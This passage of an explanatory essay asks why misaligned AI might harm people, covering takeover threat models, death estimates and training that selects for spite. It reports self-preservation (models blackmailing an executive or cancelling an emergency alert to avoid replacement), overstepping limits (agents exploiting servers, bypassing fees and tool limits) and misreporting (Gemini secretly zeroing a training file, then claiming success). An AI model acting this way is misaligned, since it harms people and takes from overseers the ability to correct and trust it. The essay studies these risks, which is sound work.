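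Finally, the AI might never get around to acting on its concern. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never pursue very small priorities well when these have little to do with their main work, even if doing so would take few resources. He considers this failure plausible but unlikely for an AI, because an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better than people at keeping track of small tasks.

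### Harm in passing by present-day AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by browsing websites and running programs, already cause small harms as a by-product of their work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes several cases in which the company's Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The models also used link-shortening services to get past limits in their own browsing tool.

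On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police during an automated test. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and perform them. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model used the page's tip form to report that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The page contained no description, and the model's instructions ruled out several kinds of action but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip among their records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

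This is the clearest case of incidental harm. The model had to fill in a form, but its task didn't depend on anyone believing what it wrote. Anthropic similarly says that Claude seems to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it adds that further analysis might change its view. If the model didn't realise that the form went to real detectives, the tip was a mistake rather than misalignment in the narrower sense.

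The other cases are mixed. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. In one case, Claude needed a tool hosted by a university and ran commands on the university's server. In another, it took data from a state agency without paying the fee. The unauthorised use was a means in both cases, because Claude did it to complete its task. The agency's loss of the fee was a by-product, because Claude would have had the same data if someone else had paid.

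Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which makes its account harder for outsiders to check. The company also took more than two months to discover the false tip, so there may be other cases it hasn't found.

More serious incidents have happened in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed in 9 of 43 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that this affected real people and organisations. In September, Anthropic had examined four earlier incidents and blamed them partly on "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, but found no sign of goals beyond the task. When its researchers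 reran parts of the worst incident, stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A system completely indifferent to people would have had no reason to stop even then, unless it had learned that attacking real systems was against the rules.

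## When would an AI have reason to harm people as a means?

An AI that harms people as a means gains something from the harm, unlike one that kills people with waste heat. It could gain in three main ways. It might remove people who could interfere with it, like the islanders with their off switch. It might use people, or things they own, as material, energy or labour, as in Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms. Or it might hurt or threaten some people to make others comply, as a kidnapper does. The philosopher Warren Quinn made a similar distinction between harming people to get them out of the way and harming them to benefit from their presence.

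These motives would end under different conditions. An AI that wants people out of the way could disarm or imprison them instead of killing them, if that were easy and safe enough. An AI that uses people would stop once a machine did the job better, although it might then have no reason to keep them alive. Threats only work on people who believe complying will protect them or someone they care about, so an AI that relied on threats would have to leave some people alive.

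When an AI takes land that people need, those who starve die as a by-product. But if farmers defend their fields and the AI kills them to stop them interfering, their deaths are a means of taking the land.

### From useful goals to harm

The best-known argument that an AI would have such motives comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, protect their goals from modification and acquire resources. In 2012 Bostrom stated a more general version, now known as the instrumental convergence thesis. The argument has three steps.

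1. A capable AI has a final goal and chooses actions that it expects to advance that goal.
2. Surviving, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources would all make success more likely, for a wide range of final goals and situations.
3. Many capable AIs will therefore pursue these five things, whatever their final goals are.

None of these steps requires malice. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* describes a hypothetical assistant asked to buy a great television at a great price. It might deceive the seller or exploit a security flaw simply because doing so would help it get a cheap television.

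But nothing in them mentions people either. To conclude that an AI would harm people, we need three more premises.

4. People have something the AI wants, or could stop the AI from getting it.
5. Harming them works better for the AI than trading with them, persuading them or avoiding them, after allowing for the risk of failure and retaliation.
6. The AI doesn't care enough about people, or about rules against harming them, to give up the gain.

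Omohundro's list of methods shows why the fifth premise matters. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he writes that if others have resources, AI systems will be motivated to take them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. An AI that only wanted the resources would choose whichever method got it the most at the least risk. If people could easily shut it down, that method might well be trade.

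The fourth premise can also fail, because one party can sometimes gain power without anyone else losing it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has complete power over the order. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way. People and a misaligned AI are closer to that situation.

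In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) focuses on whether an AI would have scruples. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Showing that power would be useful to an AI is therefore not enough. The AI would also have to want power so much that it would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it.

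Thorstad thinks language models may understand morality too well to harm people as a means. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model that answers an ethical question correctly may still act differently when it has a task to complete, as several models did in the blackmail experiments described below.

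### What convergence can predict

Tarsney tests the thesis on an imaginary agent with randomly chosen final goals. He counts an option as more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes. On some versions of this definition, the agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful option. But many pairs of options can't be ranked by power.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto would let the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost would let it raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest equally likely. An agent that is happy with nine outcomes and dreads the tenth prefers the veto, which guarantees a good result, while the boost would give it 11 chances in 12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 25% chance instead of the veto's 11%. To predict the choice, we need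 to know something about the agent's goals.

Absolute power is an exception. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty could not be in a better position, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most useful for predicting what an AI will do if it has a good chance of near-total control. Even then, the AI might not seek control if it expected to do very well without it, or if trying had serious drawbacks. The thesis is less useful in a world of many powerful parties where none can hope to dominate.

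*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override an AI makes almost any goal the AI might have harder to achieve. It concedes that this is "an incentive, not a prediction", because the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, which depends largely on how powerful the AI is compared with people.

### Why the motive depends on power

Suppose an AI compares how likely it is to gain lasting control if it leaves people alive and if it tries to kill them. The figures in this table are invented.

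| The AI's position | Chance of control if it spares people | Chance if it tries to kill them | Cost of sparing, as a share of the value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker than people | 2% | 1% | None |
| Much weaker, and about to be shut down | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| About as strong as people | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Vastly stronger than people | 99.9999999% | 100% | One billionth |

A much weaker AI has no reason to attack, because people would probably win and shut it down. The motive is strongest when the two sides are evenly matched and the AI may be unable to win without killing. A vastly stronger AI gains almost nothing from attacking, so even very slight concern for people could stop it. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well under one in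 a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

An approaching shutdown can give a weak AI a reason to attack that it would otherwise lack. If the shutdown means its goal will never be achieved, it has nothing to lose by attacking, even if the attack has only a tiny chance of success. But an AI that wants to survive only as a means to its goal has no such reason if its replacement will pursue the same goal just as well.

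In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover. An AI with only partial control might exterminate most people to keep it, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many. If there were many rogue AIs, at least one would be more likely to benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. But an AI might spare people because it temporarily needed human allies.

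Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion does not cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so these figures are best read as a sign that he takes killing for power about as seriously as industrial expansion, which he expects to kill around 30% of people.

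### Conflict between AI systems

Christiano puts conflict between powerful AIs first in his list of reasons why humanity might die, because an AI that is vastly stronger than people may still be evenly matched with another AI. To win a war, these AIs might have to develop industry quickly or seize resources from people. His second reason is that weak AIs might make threats and carry them out to force people to back down, or might find that killing people was the only way to be sure people could not endanger them. The third is that an AI might have unusual preferences, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. His last reason is that a completely indifferent AI might kill people only because it wants the resources.

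Christiano regards conflict between AIs and takeover by weak AIs as basically the same problem. In both cases, speed or extra resources that hardly matter to AIs as a whole can be crucial to an AI fighting an equally strong opponent.

A war of this kind could give an AI all three motives for harming people as a means. It might kill engineers who maintain its rival's power stations, force people to work in its own factories, or threaten a city that its rival wants to protect. Many other deaths would be by-products, as in human wars.

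Soares does not expect drawn-out fights over resources. A decisive advantage for a single AI would make any such conflict short, and he suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it would be to gain one. Greenblatt attributes slightly more deaths to industrial expansion than to takeover, but this does not clearly favour Soares, because the figure for expansion includes deaths caused by AIs racing one another, and Christiano would count many of those as deaths from conflict.

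### The risk that people build a rival

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares also gives a reason why even a vastly stronger AI might want to kill people. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. The AI could protect itself without killing anyone by making all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever people built next. It could also monitor people closely enough to stop every attempt to build a rival, even as they tried to evade the monitoring, but Soares thinks killing them would be easier than either option.

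A commenter replies that monitoring each living person with several superintelligent police AIs would use little energy compared with what the people themselves use, and that the total would be far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

Soares's argument is strongest just after a takeover, when the AI may have few machines to spare and people may still have working data centres. Even then, it could seize the data centres and the factories that make advanced chips, which people would need to build a rival. As the AI grew more powerful, guarding people would take a shrinking share of its resources. A completely indifferent AI would still kill them if that took even slightly fewer resources, but an AI with slight concern for people would probably guard them instead.

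### The blackmail experiments

Researchers can't yet observe an AI strong enough to take over, but they can put language models in situations where harming someone would serve a goal. The best-known study, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI that oversees email at a fictional company and can send messages without human approval.

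In the main version, the researchers told Alex that its primary goal was to serve American interests. Alex then learned from emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that an executive named Kyle planned to replace Alex that day with a model that shared the new outlook. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair. The emails also implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody above him was reachable in time.

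The researchers then separated the two possible motives. In one version they gave Alex no goal, and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities but perform better. They ran each model 100 times in each version. The table gives the share of runs that involved blackmail for some of the models.

| Model | Replacement and goal conflict | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
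| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

In a control version with no replacement and no goal conflict, the models had nothing to gain from blackmail, and none of them blackmailed anyone. So when models did blackmail Kyle, they did it as a means.

The purpose of the blackmail is less clear. An AI that wanted to survive only for the sake of its goal should not mind being replaced by a better AI with the same goal, and GPT-4.1 behaved as such an AI would. Claude Opus 4, however, still blackmailed Kyle in most runs. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement, while others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects that the behaviour came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

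A goal conflict could also lead models to act harmfully even without a threat of replacement. When a supposed rival company that shared Alex's goal asked for secret defence blueprints, all 16 models leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%.

In the most extreme test, Kyle was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and Alex could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Nine of the ten models cancelled it in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4 did so in 65% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 94%. The researchers had excluded models that often cancelled the alert even when they had no motive to, since those might have misunderstood the situation. Cancelling the alert was a way to stop Kyle from interfering by letting him die, whereas blackmail was a way to make him comply.

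### Were the scenarios too contrived?

Anthropic acknowledges that it repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. It also made the models choose between failing and causing harm, and placed the useful facts so close together that the models may have taken this as a suggestion to use them. When the models had an ethical way to reach their goals, they generally preferred it.

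Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute go further in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare such studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They accept that the experiments show models can produce harmful behaviour, but think the results reveal little about how often models would do so in less contrived situations. A model that behaves harmfully in an experiment may be playing a role, and may not behave that way elsewhere.

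One result complicates this objection. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. If the model was just giving the testers the drama they seemed to want, one would expect more blackmail when it said it was in a test. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

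Later work at Anthropic partly supports the comparison with acting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Playing a role may explain where the behaviour comes from, but a model with access to real email could still do real harm while playing a ruthless character.

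*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up by Gomez, giving ten models an externally governed channel for raising concerns reduced blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21%. We would expect this drop if the blackmail was a means, since the channel gave the models a legitimate alternative. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 sometimes used sensitive information to apply pressure even without a goal conflict or an imminent threat to their autonomy. Either they had some other goal in these runs, or the presence of a compromising secret was enough to prompt them to use it.

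### How newer models behave

Newer models do much better in the original scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes 48 runs of the blackmail and espionage scenarios on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of GPT-5.4. The models never took the harmful action. But each combination of model, scenario and prompt was run only three times, so the test could easily have missed rare failures. The scenarios had also been public long enough that developers may have trained their models to refuse them.

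Anthropic did train one of the four, Claude Haiku 4.5, on similar scenarios. According to Kutasov and colleagues, such training makes a low blackmail rate hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the same kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training a model to give users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in the tests about as much as the researchers' best training on similar scenarios, with a small fraction of the data. The model also did better in a broader assessment.

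*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, an AI lab planned to train a model in a way that Gemini 3.1 Pro believed would stop the model from withdrawing consent. The project lead had overruled Gemini's objection. In one run, Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would just restart it, so it secretly replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported that the training had succeeded. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once in 20 runs. Ten other models never did so in 200 runs, though many of them interfered openly.

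Here the deception was a means of protecting another model, so an AI can act against the people it works for even when its own survival is not at stake. The researchers looked for scenarios that would make particular models fail, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. Twelve of Gemini's 20 runs also included a statement that it might be in a test.

Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs, rejected code from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article attacking him personally. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. If they are right, harming his reputation was a means of getting the code accepted. But a blackmailer usually threatens to publish first, and this agent published straight away. One way to check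 its motive would have been to accept the code and see whether the agent took the article down.

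## Why is a wish to harm people usually judged unlikely?

In the blackmail experiments, the models that harmed Kyle had something to gain. Few researchers expect an AI to harm people as an end in itself, as AM does in Ellison's story. In Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, Greenblatt calls active motives to kill people "pretty unlikely, but not impossible". Researchers commonly argue that such a goal would be very specific, that developers don't reward it, that human hatred comes from an evolutionary history AI doesn't share, and that an AI that reflected on its goals would probably drop it. The first three arguments are weaker for systems trained on human writing than for an arbitrary machine.

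### A narrow target

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to care about people in the way people would want, because very few of the goals it could have would lead it to look after them well. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online companion to their book, they describe goals that resemble "free people getting what they want" but turn out badly. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might count nearly all living things equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

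A goal of making people suffer has to pick out people from everything else in the universe, and it has to concern their suffering rather than, say, their number or the sounds they make. If training gave an AI an arbitrary goal, that goal would probably have nothing to do with people, and torturing them would be about as unlikely as helping them flourish.

But training doesn't pick goals at random. One reader of Redwood Research's notes points out that listing possible minds doesn't show how likely each one is, and that companies are deliberately trying to build something like a human mind. Another reader replies that developers don't fully understand the process by which they grow these systems, so the result may differ from what they intended. Even so, language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about people, which makes a goal about people far more likely than a random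 draw would. Greenblatt says one way an AI could come to want people dead is by latching onto them because they were so prominent in its training.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs pick up preferences from whatever they read about. They suspect that this is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal ancestry. They add that if AIs did work this way, an AI with no bias towards things people speak fondly of would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven. Human writing does have such a bias, and developers strengthen it by training models to be considerate. The prominence of people in the data therefore makes both kind and hostile goals more likely, but should favour the kind ones.

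Training an AI to care about people carries a risk, because a system that has learned what is good for people also knows what is bad for them, and a small fault could turn one goal into the other. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an AI's goal could concern any of a million subjects, people are one of them, and a goal about people is as likely to be hostile as kind. If training picked a goal at random, the chance of a hostile one would be one in two million. Now suppose developers always give the AI a goal about people's welfare, but one time in a thousand a fault reverses it, such as a wrong sign in the program that calculates rewards. A hostile goal is now 2,000 times as likely, although kind goals have gone from almost impossible to almost certain. Developers would probably notice a complete reversal quickly, unless the system could hide it.

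In one respect, hostility is also easier to produce in an AI than kindness, because it requires less precision. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of what hurts people could still kill everyone, whereas a similar error about what is good for them might keep it from doing them any good at all.

### What developers reward

Developers train models to be useful and polite, and they have no commercial reason to produce one that hates its users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses a strong version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Some people think that AI, like a robot vacuum cleaner, won't start murdering people because there is "nowhere for such impulses to come from".

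Amodei rejects this because developers have already seen plenty of behaviour they didn't want, including obsessions, flattery, deception, blackmail and cheating. But some of it is easy to explain by what training rewards. Flattery can please the people who rate a model's answers, and cheating can raise the model's score. Hatred wouldn't help with most tasks, so it would need some other origin.

Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told a Claude model not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. The model cheated, and afterwards it also behaved destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks it had concluded that it must be a "bad person" and acted accordingly. Anthropic solved the problem by telling the model that it should cheat whenever it could, because this would help the company understand its training environments. Cheating then no longer implied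 anything bad about the model's character.

In an experiment Amodei describes, a model behaved destructively although nobody had rewarded it for being destructive in general. Something like malice can therefore appear without developers rewarding it. The experiment used training environments that Anthropic uses in practice, which makes the result harder to dismiss as an artefact of a contrived test. It also resembles other experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task leads to broad bad behaviour. But destructive behaviour can have many motives, and Amodei's account doesn't establish that the model wanted anyone to suffer.

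### Hatred without evolution

Anger and hatred were probably useful to our ancestors. A person known for taking revenge was a risky target for thieves, and hostility to outsiders may have helped groups win fights over land and food. An AI that learns to write software gains nothing from holding a grudge, so there is no obvious reason its training would produce one.

If the fact that AIs did not evolve is a reason to doubt that they will hate people, it is about as good a reason to doubt that they will care even slightly about people. Byrnes relies on a version of this argument when he predicts a callous superintelligence. Taken alone, the argument makes indifference more likely than hatred or kindness.

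Language models may learn spite from human writing, without the evolutionary causes that produced it in people. A model trained to predict human writing has to predict threats, war propaganda and the speeches of fictional murderers, and doing this well requires representing how a vindictive person thinks. This doesn't mean the model will act that way when nobody asks it to, just as an actor can play Iago without coming to hate Othello. Training could also recreate some of the evolutionary causes if it made AIs compete in ways that rewarded spite.

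### Would a hostile goal survive reflection?

Greenblatt thinks an AI with a hostile goal from training would probably adopt something less specific on reflection. Harming the particular people alive at the time of its takeover would be an oddly narrow goal for a system that could spread through many galaxies. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect that even if an AI began by wanting people to get what they want, this preference probably wouldn't last once the AI started to reflect and modify itself.

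However, an AI that wants to harm people has a reason to keep that goal, since less harm would happen if it gave the goal up. Reflection would remove the goal only if the AI had another standard by which it looked arbitrary or mistaken. Some people give up a grudge after thinking it over, but others turn it into an ideology. An AI might likewise extend its hostility from living humans to every creature like them. Greenblatt allows that hostile goals picked up in training could make the wider future somewhat worse than an empty universe, though probably much less bad than one optimised for suffering.

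His argument also seems to count against an AI caring slightly about people, since that concern is just as local. He answers that an AI could have a more general value that happens to protect us, such as respect for what existing intelligent beings want. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests something similar, and adds that such an AI would also leave a civilisation of octopus people alone. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that an AI would by its own nature care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive.

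After reflecting on its values, an AI could keep one that happens to threaten us, such as a general contempt for weaker beings, as easily as it could keep respect for them. People write far more in praise of respect than of contempt, so a system that learned its values from their writing would be more likely to end up with respect. But nobody has yet been able to check which values a superintelligence would keep after reflecting.

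Even a weak wish to harm could matter, because Christiano's point that a tiny preference could decide whether people live also applies to AIs that "may just not like humans very much". But a slight dislike would make no difference if the AI was going to kill people anyway out of indifference. It would matter only if the AI had some reason to spare them, such as a possible reward from aliens, and the dislike outweighed that reason.

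### Personas instead of a single goal

Amodei doubts that real AI systems are planners with a definite goal, as these arguments mostly assume. He calls the claim that training on many different tasks will inevitably teach models to seek power a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for proof. The claim assumes that a model is obsessed with one narrow goal and treats everything else as a means to it. Amodei says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex. Models inherit many humanlike motivations, or personas, from the text they are first trained on. A persona is a bundle of traits that a model can express as a character. In his view, later training mostly selects among these personas instead of creating a new goal.

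If he is right, the narrow-target argument is much weaker, because history and fiction already contain thousands of cruel characters and training would not have to assemble one by chance. Amodei gives several examples of how an AI might attack humanity without seeking power in the usual way, and the two tests classify them differently.

| Amodei's example | Kind of harm |
|---|---|
| An AI has read many stories about AIs that rebel, and comes to expect this of itself | A means if it behaves like Skynet, an end if it behaves like AM |
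| An AI decides that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals or driving species extinct | A means if it wants to protect animals, an end if it wants to punish people |
| An AI concludes that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players | A means to winning, or a mistake if it doesn't realise that the players are real |
| An AI develops a violent or paranoid personality | An end if it enjoys violence, a means if it thinks it is defending itself |
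| An AI likes the idea of being an "evil mastermind" | An end if it wants its victims to suffer, a means if it only wants the power |

Every example except the video game could involve a wish to harm, but none requires one. Amodei doesn't estimate how likely they are. He denies that theory shows misalignment to be inevitable or even probable, and argues only that the risk is real because so many strange things can go wrong.

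A dangerous persona would also have to last, because taking over the world would probably require a model to stay in character through a long and complicated plan. A model that plays a villain in one conversation may drop the role in the next. Amodei, however, expects some odd behaviours to be coherent and persistent, especially as models learn to do longer tasks.

Amodei compares the danger to the small fraction of people who cause severe harm despite a normal moral education, because of psychopathy, trauma or an obsession. He also notes that people with both the skill and the will to commit mass murder for no benefit are rare. Rarity is less reassuring for AI, because a personality that was rare among models could still be shared by an enormous number of AIs at once. A developer can run millions of copies of one model, and Amodei points out that different companies use similar training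 methods, which may fail in similar ways.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research give the most detailed published estimates by motive, all of which are conditional on misaligned AIs having already taken over.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
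| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | no figure | 5% | 25% |
| Active motives to kill | 8% | 4% | no figure |

Greenblatt derives the first figure from his estimates of how much AIs would care. He gives an 85% chance that they have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight reason isn't enough. People would survive industrial expansion in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of cases. But he also gives perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger reason, one that would justify using more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. He thinks this reduces the 20% to about 15%, which raises the survival rate to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%. That leaves a 28% chance that people don't survive the expansion, which he lowers to about 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

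If we treat the three causes as independent, the chance that people avoid extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78%. That leaves about a 22% chance of extinction, close to the 25% Greenblatt gives. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of people killed is therefore 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51%, which he gives as around 50%.

Without active motives to kill, the same calculation gives a 19% chance of extinction instead of 22%. Doubling the 4% assigned to these motives would add only about three more percentage points, so a reader could disagree quite strongly with Greenblatt about hostility and still reach a similar total.

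These are one author's rough guesses, and he says he ran out of time to discuss some of his reasoning. The 8% is also an imperfect estimate of terminal harm, because his definition of death includes drastic changes to people without their consent, such as rewiring everyone's brain to make them approve of the AI. He also counts killings that carry out a threat, perhaps on behalf of another AI that pays for them, which would be harm as a means.

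But his figures leave out outcomes as bad as death, or worse, that don't fit his definition. An AI that wanted to keep people alive and make them suffer might therefore hardly affect his totals, so an estimate of deaths is the wrong measure for someone worried about a machine like AM.

### How other estimates compare

Greenblatt's estimates have changed considerably. Under Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he had earlier given a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which implies about a 33% chance that a takeover would cause extinction. He later reduced the 50% to perhaps 20%. In the discussion of Redwood Research's notes, he became more pessimistic again and raised the chance that most people die from industrial expansion from 25% to about 35%. This increase of about 10 percentage points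 is larger than the 8% he gives to active motives.

In his reply to Soares, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He ranked the motives but did not give each a probability. His view still seems similar. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his statement on joining OpenAI's board in September 2026. He expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and writes that "most people could die" if that happens.

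Other well-known estimates don't separate the motives. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, a figure Carlsmith had already raised by May 2022. The estimate covers misaligned AIs that permanently disempower humanity, whether they want power to hurt people or to make paperclips while letting everyone live.

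Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, instead looked for sets of events that an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction might belong to. From these, he estimated that the share of control over the world AI would gain was far larger than the chance of human extinction. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, but it supports Greenblatt and Christiano's view that AIs could take power without killing everyone.

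The more pessimistic readers of Greenblatt's notes mostly don't cite hatred as the motive either. One thinks the most plausible reason for an AI to exterminate people is to make its takeover safer. Another puts the chance that AIs would be nice enough to spare people at 25% at most, and personally thinks it is much lower. A third worries that an AI might slightly prefer to use the Earth for something else, such as making it beautiful or curing cancer, and could kill everyone as a result without wanting anyone dead.

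## Could training select for a wish to harm?

Training could produce an AI that wants to hurt people, without any developer intending it, if that wish happened to raise the AI's score. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with AI causing suffering on a vast scale, has studied this possibility for several years. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by three of its researchers (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), defines spite as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what other agents want.

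Spite can be general, vengeful or aimed at a group. A generally spiteful agent wants to frustrate everyone. A vengeful agent wants to harm those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent with group spite wants to harm people because they belong to a particular group, as in many genocides. Macé and colleagues think general spite is rare in humans but the wish to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous. If AIs were similar, an AI might treat people well for years and try to harm them only when they tried to retrain it.

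### A formula for spite

A simple way to write what an outcome is worth to a spiteful agent is

value = own payoff − *s* × the other's payoff

where *s* measures the strength of the spite. An agent with *s* = 0 is indifferent to the other. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) uses a formula of this kind, with the degree of spite between 0 and 1. The formula shows why Macé and colleagues worry about wars between AIs. If a war would destroy 10 units on each side, an agent with *s* = 0.5 counts its loss as only 5.

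Suppose an agent can choose between two actions in a game with one rival.

| Action | Agent's points | Rival's points | Value if *s* = 0 | Value if *s* = 0.25 | Value if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 |

An agent prefers B if its *s* is above 0.25. If developers keep the agents that score the most points, they will favour those that choose A. But if they keep whichever agent comes first in each game, they will favour those that choose B, because B wins by 8 to 2 while A only ties. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* describes the same contrast in evolutionary theory. Spite cannot evolve in the standard model, but it can in a modified version by Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), where strategies spread according to how far they beat their opponents.

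Choosing B doesn't prove that an agent is spiteful, since it may only want to win. A third action, C, that gives the agent 7 points and the rival −50 would help to distinguish these motives. An agent that only wants to come first has no reason to prefer C to B, because it wins either way. But an agent with *s* = 0.25 values C at 19.5 and B at 7.5, so it would give up a point to do the extra damage.

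The incentive is weaker in larger contests, as the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld discusses in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. In a two-player contest for first place, one player's loss is always the other's gain. If 40 players compete on their total scores, an agent that chooses B over A gains ground on one rival but falls 2 points further behind the other 38. But Oesterheld notes that if only two players have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, each still has a strong reason to harm the other.

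Relative scoring can reward spite only if the model can also lower its rival's score. Developers often train language models by comparing several answers to the same question and rewarding those that beat the average. One answer normally can't make another worse, so the model gains nothing from spite.

### Other ways spite could arise

In the contest for first place, harming the rival is a direct proxy for reward. Macé and colleagues describe three other mechanisms.

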